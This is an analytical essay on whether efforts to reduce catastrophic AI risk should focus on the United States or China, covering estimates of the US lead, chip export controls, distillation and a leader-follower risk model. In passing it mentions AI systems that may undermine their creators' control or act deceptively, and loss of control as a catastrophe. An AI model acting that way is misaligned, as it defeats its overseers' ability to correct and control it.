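# Where to work on reducing catastrophic AI risk when the United States leads at the frontier

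## The question: where to work when one country is ahead

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. American companies build the strongest ones. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The best Chinese model on the index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the start-up Moonshot AI. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, also placed OpenAI, Google and Meta ahead of their Chinese competitors.

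China has more AI developers than the United States, but they have less money. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, divides the Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. It estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Chinese companies also have far less compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Most of them make their best models open-weight, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the models.

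The United States is therefore the leader and China the follower. A common measure of the gap is the lead, which is how many months ago the leader had the follower's current capability. 80,000 Hours estimates the lead at about six months.

Four kinds of catastrophe are at issue. In a loss of control, AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop them. In misuse, people use an AI system to cause large-scale harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Competition over AI could also lead the two countries into war, and a government or small group that alone controls very capable systems could use them to seize power that no one else could take back. *The US AI policy landscape*, from 80,000 Hours, suggests liability rules for misuse, international agreements or control of advanced chips for conflict, and required safety tests before deployment for an AI takeover.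 The choice of remedy affects which country to work in, because a single government can require safety tests, but an international agreement needs at least two.

Funders, policy organisations and individuals face different choices about where to work. A funder can split a budget and change the split next year. A policy organisation chooses which specialists to hire and which officials to brief. Someone choosing a career has less freedom, because some options rule out others. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, as 80,000 Hours notes in *AI policy in the US government*. Long stays in China may make an American security clearance harder to get, according to Helen Toner of Georgetown University, whom 80,000 Hours cites in *China-related AI safety and governance*. Someone who works in Beijing first may therefore be unable to work for the US government later.

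Diplomacy on AI already involves both the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, he said that presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Officials with limited negotiating time still have to decide which agreements to press for and how much a joint rule is worth compared with a domestic one.

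### Three meanings of location

"Working on AI risk in the United States" can mean that the work takes place there, that it aims to change the behaviour of people there, or that it benefits people there. Work often fits some of these meanings but not others.

Suppose Congress required American frontier developers to protect their models' parameters against theft by foreign intelligence services. Staff in Washington would draft the rule. American companies would have to change how they store their models and who has access to them. Chinese developers and others would find it harder to obtain frontier models by theft. People around the world would benefit, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and use it against anyone. A person in Lagos might gain as much from the rule as a person in Ohio. The United States would also gain a longer lead over China.

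American companies already defend themselves against a milder kind of copying called distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to reproduce its abilities. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic found five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic says its countermeasures have so far cut this collection by 90 to 99 per cent and might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. In this case, an American company is working to change the conduct of Chinese firms.

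Other jobs based in the West involve cooperating with China. 80,000 Hours suggests that people with a background in China look for policy roles at American and British AI companies, where they could start research collaborations with Chinese laboratories, or work as translators so that each side can read what the other publishes on AI. Counting people by where they work would place all of them in the West, so it would be a poor measure of how much effort is directed at each country.

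The most useful of the three meanings for dividing effort is whose behaviour the work aims to change. Where the work is done affects cost, access and which laws apply. Where the benefit falls matters less than one might expect, because a lower chance of global catastrophe helps everyone. 80,000 Hours treats such risk reduction as a global public good and makes the standard economic argument that countries tend to take too few precautions, because a country that takes one bears all the downsides, such as slower AI progress at home, and gets only a small share of the benefit. A donor who cares about people everywhere can ignore borders when adding up benefits, but a national government probably won't, because it answers to its own voters or its own party.

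### The case for concentrating on the leader

80,000 Hours expects the US federal government to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world, since it has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and over key parts of the chip supply chain. It is a short step from there to the view that people and money should go to the United States first. The step rests on four premises:

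1. The United States will be ahead when dangerous capabilities appear.
2. The danger comes mainly from whoever is ahead.
3. A lead gives the leader room to be careful, and outside effort can get the leader to use it.
4. One more unit of effort achieves at least as much in the United States as in China.

In the fourth premise, "achieves" has to mean that one more researcher, or one more million dollars, removes at least as large a share of the risk from American systems as it would of the risk from Chinese systems. Because American systems carry more of the risk, multiplying the share by the risk shows that the next unit of effort removes more risk in the United States. The total risk removed by that unit, given the effort that others already make, is the marginal value of effort. If "achieves" referred to this total, the fourth premise would be the same as the conclusion and the other three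 would be unnecessary.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If China were ahead by the time dangerous capabilities appeared, the danger would come mainly from Chinese systems, and someone who had spent ten years building relationships in Washington would have built them with the government of the country that was behind. Because a policy career takes years to yield any influence, the lead that matters is a future one, and today's rankings are only indirect evidence of it.

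Suppose instead that the United States stays ahead, but that a given level of capability is just as dangerous in the follower's hands. 80,000 Hours expects any worry about the most powerful American model to apply to a Chinese one about six months later, and if the Chinese model is open-weight, nobody can recall it. In that case, careful American developers would have delayed the danger. The delay could help a good deal if people used it to prepare defences, but much of the risk would remain in places where rules for American companies do not apply.

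The leading country might also have no room to be careful, or might refuse to use it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has argued that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts", and an official who believes this will see a month of safety testing as a month given to China. Some work would still be useful, such as a quick method for detecting deceptive behaviour in a model, since it takes the developer almost no time. Campaigns for slower or more cautious development would fail. Effort could then achieve as much in the United States as in China only because it would achieve very little in either, in which case the money should go to something else altogether. The newsletter ChinaTalk rejects Sacks's conclusion in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* It argues that Chinese developers gain so much by following American ones that an American slowdown would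 shrink the lead less than people assume, which strengthens the case for the United States to regulate without waiting for an agreement with Beijing.

Finally, even if nearly all of the risk arises in the United States, the next person might do more good in China. This would happen if the people already in Washington had taken the best opportunities, or if American companies had stopped listening. Gul's count of companies favors working in the United States, because a campaigner who wants every frontier developer to adopt some safety practice has three American firms to persuade and dozens of Chinese ones. But each person who moves to Washington leaves slightly less useful work for the next, so a successful campaign to concentrate effort there would gradually weaken the fourth premise of the argument for doing so.

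An argument with four premises is also less secure than it seems when each premise is read on its own. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because a long lead makes it more likely both that the United States stays in front and that it has time to spare. A premise that is only partly true weakens the argument but doesn't reverse it.

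### The case for work on China

The opposing case starts with how close China is to the United States. *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, by 80,000 Hours, ranks China well above Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in AI, partly because it has frontier models of its own. Its developers trail the Americans by months, while training a specialist or negotiating a treaty takes years. 80,000 Hours also estimated that only around 100 people worldwide worked full-time on China–Western coordination over AI in 2021, so one more should make a large difference. Precautions that one country takes alone may not last, because the other country's developers eventually reach the same capabilities, and each side has a reason to cut corners while it fears losing. On this view, a lasting solution needs commitments from both governments, and the people who draft them must start training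 long before the talks to understand both governments well enough.

### How the advice has changed since 2018

80,000 Hours has advised people to work on both countries for most of this period, and its guidance is a fair record of how the case for China has developed. Todd and Tse (2018), in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, added "China specialists" to the organisation's list of priority careers. An edited version of the guide is now on its website as *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. It places China after the United States and the United Kingdom among the countries likely to shape transformative AI, and includes the United Kingdom only because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The guide's modest aim was to have 10 to 20 people with serious expertise within a few years, perhaps four of them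 working on AI.

The guide also warns against outreach in China. A badly chosen first message is hard to take back, and the government could blacklist an organisation permanently. Even the Chinese name then in use for effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours came from, sounded like a political ideology. The group preferred a few strong connections with Chinese experts.

Advice on the United States followed in 2019, when 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* called for a significant number of people to build expertise in US AI policy. 80,000 Hours revised the article in July 2023 and now sends readers to *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025), which describes the US government as possibly the single most important actor in how AI develops.

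By February 2022, 80,000 Hours had published a separate career review of AI work connected with China, *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2022). As evidence that Chinese researchers cared about the risks, 80,000 Hours cited a survey from early 2020 in which 71 per cent of 49 Chinese AI researchers judged the general level of concern about AI safety in China to be moderate and 6 per cent significant. The sample was small, and the respondents were judging other people's concern rather than reporting their own.

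The current version of the review has better evidence because Chinese institutions have since done more. The government has required security assessments from generative AI companies since 2023, and in its 2025 governance framework it acknowledged loss of human control as a serious threat. At a meeting in Shanghai that year, leading Chinese scientists joined others in agreeing that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. The list of possible employers, once Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and RealAI, now includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team. 80,000 Hours warns that a safety researcher who joins one of these companies might simply speed up the technology.

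80,000 Hours still rates work on AI safety and governance in China as "sometimes recommended", after a shallow investigation. It rates AI policy work in the US government as "recommended", after a medium-depth one. The broader 2018 guide to China also still has the higher rating, and the claim that the work is neglected still relies on a 2021 estimate of how many people do it. 80,000 Hours expects the typical person in China–Western coordination to have little impact and a few to have a very large one. These career ratings depend heavily on the person choosing, and they are weak evidence about where the next million dollars would do the most good.

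In *China's AI runs on American chips*, its most recent work on the subject, 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese developers keep up only with American help, so the fear that China will catch up is a weaker reason for the United States to keep going at full speed. If that is right, decisions in Washington affect what Chinese developers can build as well as what American developers do. This strengthens the case for focusing on the United States, even for someone whose main worry is China.

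## How large the US lead is and whether it will last

The first premise is that the United States will be ahead when dangerous capabilities appear. Testing it starts with the size of today's lead, and published estimates of that lead differ widely. In 2026 alone, researchers put Chinese models almost level with American ones, 6 per cent behind, four months behind and ten months behind. Many of these figures are compatible because they measure different things.

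### Months, points and chips

The lead is a length of time, the capability gap is the difference between two scores on the same day, and the compute advantage is how many times more computing power one country's developers can use. All three favour the United States, but they can change at different speeds or in opposite directions.

Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show that the capability gap can jump while the lead, measured in time, barely changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, then the best American model on the index, scored 157.7, so the gap was about 6 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap grew to almost 8 points, but the lead grew by only three days, because Kimi K2.6 was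 still level with the American frontier of the previous autumn.

The faster AI improves, the fewer months a given gap in index points represents. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points equals about seven months. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the same gap would equal about three and a half months, and a seven-month lead would mean a gap of about 16 points. A lead that stays the same in months therefore means a larger gap in capability when AI improves faster.

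Compute is only an input, and later developers need less of it to reach the same capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The models scored 150.0 and 148.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of xAI's Grok 4 five months later with less than a hundredth of the compute. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they are several times too high, a large advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of months rather than years. None of the three quantities measures catch-up time, which is how long China would need to draw level if American developers stopped.

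### What the measurements found

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which compared American and Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model and looked for the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. China was seven months behind on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier during the period was American.

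Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones for January to May 2026. This is close to comparing China with the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the American frontier was closed. Open models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points. But the test for catching up was lenient, because an open model passed if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the index. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months, close to the seven that 8 points would suggest. The fall from seven months to four is therefore poor evidence that China caught up in early 2026. Epoch's earlier comparison of open and closed models found an average lag of three months up to October 2025, so on that measure the lag grew slightly.

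The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI may be biased, since the US government is competing with China's, but it published its scores and checked its set-up by reproducing Zhipu's own results on two benchmarks.

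Estimates of the US lead are larger when the test questions are secret. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, made before GLM-5.2 came out. He found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards questions they have seen, or similar ones, and Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories do so, perhaps without meaning to. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes buying training data for the benchmarks on which a company trails as normal practice across much of the industry. The larger gap on private tests therefore suggests that Chinese developers gain more from training towards benchmarks, not that American developers avoid it.

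In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a separate Epoch index to compare cyber ability alone, and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months before. In November 2026 that figure circulated as a general estimate of the gap, including in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute had given a similar range for cyber tasks in July, four to seven months. In August, Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.3 outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Zhipu chose that benchmark itself, and a model can lead on one benchmark and still trail on an index of several.

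The most recent scores are from the Artificial Analysis index. Ahmed reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which puts the American model 38 per cent higher. In June the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 was about 17 per cent. Between June and November, Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates the index, so these figures don't show that the gap doubled.

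### Why a few per cent can be many months

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and described the gap as "effectively closed". David Sacks estimated the lead at six to nine months. Both could be right, because Stanford measures the gap in benchmark performance, not time, as the website Tech Jack Solutions points out. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) presented the two figures as rival answers to the same question.

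Part of the explanation is that many benchmarks have become too easy. A model that improves from 90 to 95 per cent correct gains the same 5 percentage points as one that improves from 50 to 55, but it has halved its errors. CAISI's overall scale accounts for this by using the odds of success, with each tenfold rise in the odds adding 400 points. On that scale, going from 90 to 95 per cent adds about 130 points, while going from 50 to 55 adds about 35.

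CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models, in per cent, show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
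| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

US and Chinese models are roughly tied on mathematics and science tests, but on PortBench and ExploitBench, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as GPT-5.5. PortBench is private, so Zhipu could not have prepared for it. But the gap is just as large on ExploitBench, which is public, so it depends on how hard a test is as well as on whether it is private. When most of the tests in an average are easy, the average gap will be only a few per cent even if one side is far ahead on the hard ones.

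Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates have the same weakness. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's analysts put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. The same article reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85 on programming tasks in a computer terminal, but 13 and 26 respectively on long programming projects.

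Percentages also depend on where a scale starts, and Epoch's index has no natural zero. The average gap of 8 points is about 5 per cent of the leading American model's score, but that percentage doesn't show whether the gap is small. The frontier takes about seven months to rise by 8 points.

Estimates of the US lead also differ depending on who picks the tests. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counted 19 on which Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third, behind both.

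Unreleased models make the true lead longer than the public one. In CAISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners, scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, well above either American model in the table. Epoch leaves out models without enough public results and says its estimate may therefore be too low. A government can also widen this gap suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off access for everyone. A comparison of the models on sale that week would have shown a shorter American lead, although American developers had lost no ability. Chinese companies may also be starting to hold models back. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary, which would make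 comparisons of open and closed models overstate how far China is behind.

Distillation, by contrast, makes the US lead look smaller than it is. When a Chinese developer trains a model on Claude's answers, the model improves. The improvement can be real, but it is weaker evidence of what the developer could achieve alone. Distillation also adds nothing to China's compute, and copying cannot by itself take a developer past the model it copies.

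A US lead of six to ten months in general ability as of mid-2026 fits this evidence better than a lead of four months. Epoch's stricter test and CAISI's overall assessment both put the lead at six months, private benchmarks suggest a longer one, and including unreleased American models would raise both estimates. The scores on difficult tasks are hard to reconcile with parity.

### Chips and rented computing power

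Whether the lead lasts depends first on chips, since the best ones are American designs and the US restricts their sale through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, restated that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country.

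That requirement applied to exporting chips, so Chinese companies could still rent them. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this loophole, but the bill had not passed the Senate when Anthropic published its paper in May.

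BIS then issued a rule, effective 19 November 2026, that requires certain overseas data centres to have a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Guidance of 1 December gave some existing providers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will consider each request separately, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it grants.

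The rule could matter a great deal. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it overseas and another fifth from smuggled chips. If the United States cut off both completely, China would lose more than two-fifths of its computing power.

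A complete cut-off is unlikely, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips and middlemen may find capacity to lease in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot is already looking for more capacity in Europe. Some companies are more exposed than others. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones.

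The first signs of delay come from anonymous sources inside or close to the companies. One told The Business Times that the new rule could delay Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. These sources may have reasons to exaggerate, such as persuading Washington to relent or Beijing to help.

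Longer intervals between a follower's releases would lengthen the measured US lead. Between releases, the follower falls another day behind each day the frontier keeps moving, so its average lag is its lag on release day plus half the interval. Lengthening the interval from six months to 12 would add three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before a release. These figures would apply to China as a whole only if no other Chinese developer released a better model in the meantime.

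American policy also loosened in 2026. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reports that since 15 January BIS has reviewed applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. China then in effect blocked H200 imports so that its developers would buy Chinese chips. Large numbers of H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage became severe. The supply of chips to China thus depends on decisions by both governments, and Washington both tightened and loosened its controls within a single year.

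### Copying and theft

Distillation offers a way around a shortage of chips. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that the growing use of distillation in China could undercut the chip controls. American companies have become better at stopping it, and one of The Business Times' sources blames their safeguards for part of GLM-5.5's delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation soon slows smaller updates because it hurts post-training, in which developers refine a finished model for particular tasks. He said that losing compute affects the next generation of models because it hurts pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

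Sources disagree about how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Anthropic, which sells models that compete with Chinese ones, says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation, but it doesn't say how much each contributes. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's design, and Interconnects judges that the progress of GLM-5.3 is "really not a distillation story". If distillation contributes little, better defences against it will add little to the US lead. Zhipu's delay is some evidence that the defences matter, but chips became scarcer in the same weeks, and we can't tell from one late model which of the two caused the delay.

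A single theft of a model's parameters would reduce the US lead, measured in months, almost to zero, even if the United States remained ahead in chips and talent. Distillation takes months and produces an imperfect copy, whereas a thief would have the model itself. American developers would still have more compute, so they could run more copies and train a successor sooner.

### What China can supply for itself

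In the longer term, China's position depends on making its own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans predicting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it struggles to make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun producing a generation of this memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

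Chinese chips show signs of progress as well. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 it was among the three most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to Gul. Popularity there partly reflects price, so the ranking is better evidence that Chinese chips can train a useful model than that they can train a frontier one. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

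Critics of the export controls argue that cutting China off from foreign chips speeds up its efforts to make its own. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and remains far behind. Both could be right, since the controls could hold China back for several years but make it more self-sufficient in the 2030s. China's refusal of the H200 suggests that Beijing is willing to accept that trade-off.

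China has plenty of cheap electricity, which would matter more if it had the chips to use it. It also has excellent engineers, but a Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times fears that they will leave for other jobs or countries if they have no chips to work with. The start-ups are also financially weak, because they make losses and must keep releasing models to raise funds. The technology giants have other income and get the best Chinese chips first, so a long shortage would probably leave China with fewer developers, most of them large.

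For now, China has enough developers that one or two could fail badly without removing the country from the frontier, as Gul observes. The US lead is measured against the best Chinese model at a given time, whoever makes it, so only one of those developers needs to succeed to shorten it. A chip shortage, however, affects all of them at once.

Anthropic expects the American advantage to reinforce itself, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments produce better methods, and strong models increasingly help to build their successors. The record so far only partly supports this, because American developers have had far more compute since 2023 but their lead has not grown steadily. Anthropic's expectation may prove more accurate over the next few years if AI systems take over much of the research.

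### Today's lead and the lead that matters

A simple example shows how quickly today's lead loses its value as evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States is seven months ahead and that the lead then drifts at random, with no tendency to grow or shrink. Let the standard deviation of the change over one year, which measures its typical size, be six months. Random changes partly cancel out, so over *t* years the standard deviation is 6√*t* months. If the changes follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the probability that the United States is ahead after *t* years is

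P(ahead) = Φ(7 / (6√*t*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. After two years the fraction is 7/8.5, or 0.82, and the probability is about 80 per cent. After nine years it is 7/18, or 0.39, and the probability is about 65 per cent.

A steady trend would change these results more than the random drift does. The table also includes versions where the lead tends to grow or shrink by three months a year.

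| Years from now | No trend | Lead tends to grow | Lead tends to shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 95% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | 55% |
| 5 | 70% | 95% | 28% |
| 9 | 65% | 97% | 13% |

The three versions give fairly similar answers one year out, but nine years out they range from near certainty that the United States is ahead to near certainty that it isn't. Someone who cares about the next two years can rely largely on today's measurements, but looking ahead to the mid-2030s requires a view on Chinese chips and American export policy.

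These are the chances that the United States is ahead on a particular date, which are higher than the chances that it stays ahead throughout. If the lead has no trend, the chance that China never catches up is only about 59 per cent over two years and 30 per cent over nine. This matters if dangerous capabilities arrive gradually, because China could be ahead for some of that time.

The yearly change of six months is a guess, though Epoch's range of four to 14 months in under three years makes it plausible. Some of that range reflects the timing of releases, so the underlying lead may be steadier. The lead may also tend to return to an average. If Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, they will tend to catch up when they fall far behind and slow down when they run out of things to copy. If the lead stayed around seven months as a result, with a standard deviation of three months,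 the United States would be ahead about 99 per cent of the time, even in the long run. Theft would make a lasting lead less likely. A 5 per cent chance each year that China steals a frontier model implies a 37 per cent chance that it does so at least once in nine years, although a theft would only bring China level with the United States.

The example also needs a date for dangerous capabilities, and forecasts of that are even less certain. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic expects "transformative" systems, amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by 2028, about two years from now. If Anthropic is right about 2028, the relevant figure in the version without a trend is 80 per cent. But Anthropic has commercial reasons to expect rapid progress, and someone who gives 2028 and the mid-2030s equal chances would get about 72 per cent.

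Most forecasts favour the United States, even some that sound favourable to China. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable 5, then the best American model, by early 2027. Tang Jie of Zhipu replied that it "won't take that long". Matching a June 2026 model in early 2027 would leave China seven to nine months behind, which is where most measurements already put it, although Hindustan Times reported the exchange as a sign of Chinese confidence. Earlier in 2026, Chinese developers were pessimistic about surpassing American models before 2030.

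Anthropic's paper describes two possibilities for 2028. If the United States tightens its chip controls and stops distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. If it doesn't, China is only a few months behind, and Anthropic says in the introduction that China might overtake. Anthropic gives no probability for either possibility, and it wrote the paper to win support for the policies that lead to the first. Since then the government has tightened the rules on rented computing power and companies have strengthened their defences against distillation, so the first possibility is more likely than it was in May. Generous licensing, smuggling or a change of policy could still make the current measures fail.

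The evidence supports a probability above 80 per cent that the United States will keep its lead for the next two or three years, because the new controls make the lead more likely to grow than to shrink. For the mid-2030s, 65 per cent is a reasonable starting point, though a lower estimate would suit a reader who expects China to solve its chip problem. This changes the strength of the whole case for concentrating on the leader. The earlier figure of 41 per cent for all four premises together assumed 80 per cent for each, and lowering this one to 65 per cent reduces the total to 33 per cent. The lower figure matters most to students choosing a country to specialise in, because they will have little influence before the 2030s.

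## Which country's AI systems the danger would come from

If the United States stays ahead, American developers will probably be the first to build AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe. The second premise of the case for concentrating on the leader is the stronger claim that most of the danger would also come from American systems. Chinese developers might build equally capable systems within a year, and by default those systems would be just as dangerous. How much they would add to the total risk depends on whether the danger is loss of control, misuse, war or the seizure of power.

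### Whether the first dangerous system settles the matter

Which country leads matters most for loss of control if the first dangerous system decides the outcome for everyone. American developers might lose control of that system and nobody might be able to stop it, in which case a Chinese system built six months later would make no difference. Or they might keep control and use it to make later systems harmless, either by repairing the weaknesses a rogue system would exploit or by forcing other countries to stop building such systems. In both cases, someone worried about loss of control should focus mainly on American developers.

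But American developers might also build the system safely and leave the rest of the world as it was. Chinese developers would then build their own and run the same risk again. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the least cautious developer may then determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each developer that reached the dangerous level had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 per cent with two developers and 65 per cent with ten.

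Analysts disagree about whether the winner could stop everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack first, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. The plan also depends on the US government wanting such a regime. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear deterrent. Other analysts expect spies to erase any advantage quickly.

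Even a successful intervention might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so the leader would have to keep watch indefinitely. A government cautious enough to build the first system safely may also be reluctant to use it to police the world. Defensive measures, such as repairing vulnerable software everywhere, would need less coercion, but they would have to work against systems nobody has built yet. Each later system seems more likely than not to bring some new danger, though less than if the leader had done nothing.

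### A model with a leader and a follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November 2026, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan calculates how the risk would divide between two countries, a generic leader and a follower six months behind. The United States and China fit these roles.

The model starts when the leader has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when the leader has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes the leader 18 months at full speed, with half of its compute going to research on more capable systems, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers. The follower advances by doing its own research and picking up the leader's methods.

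Each month, each country's AI programme has some chance, which Gan calls the hazard, of causing a catastrophic AI failure or a loss of control over AI. The hazard rises with capability, because more capable systems are more dangerous to build and run. It falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the leader's full-speed rate cuts the hazard of every later system by almost two-thirds. The follower gains safety knowledge half as fast, and its programme has no hazard until it too can automate machine-learning engineering.

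Gan assigns each catastrophe to the country that causes it first, so the two countries' contributions add up to the total, apart from rounding. All columns in the table are percentages. The first three columns assume that the danger ends everywhere when one country reaches the final milestone. The last assumes that each programme stays dangerous until it reaches that milestone itself.

| What the leader does | Total | From the leader | From the follower | Total if both programmes run to completion |
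|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| Keeps its speed but spends 25% of compute on safety | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 |
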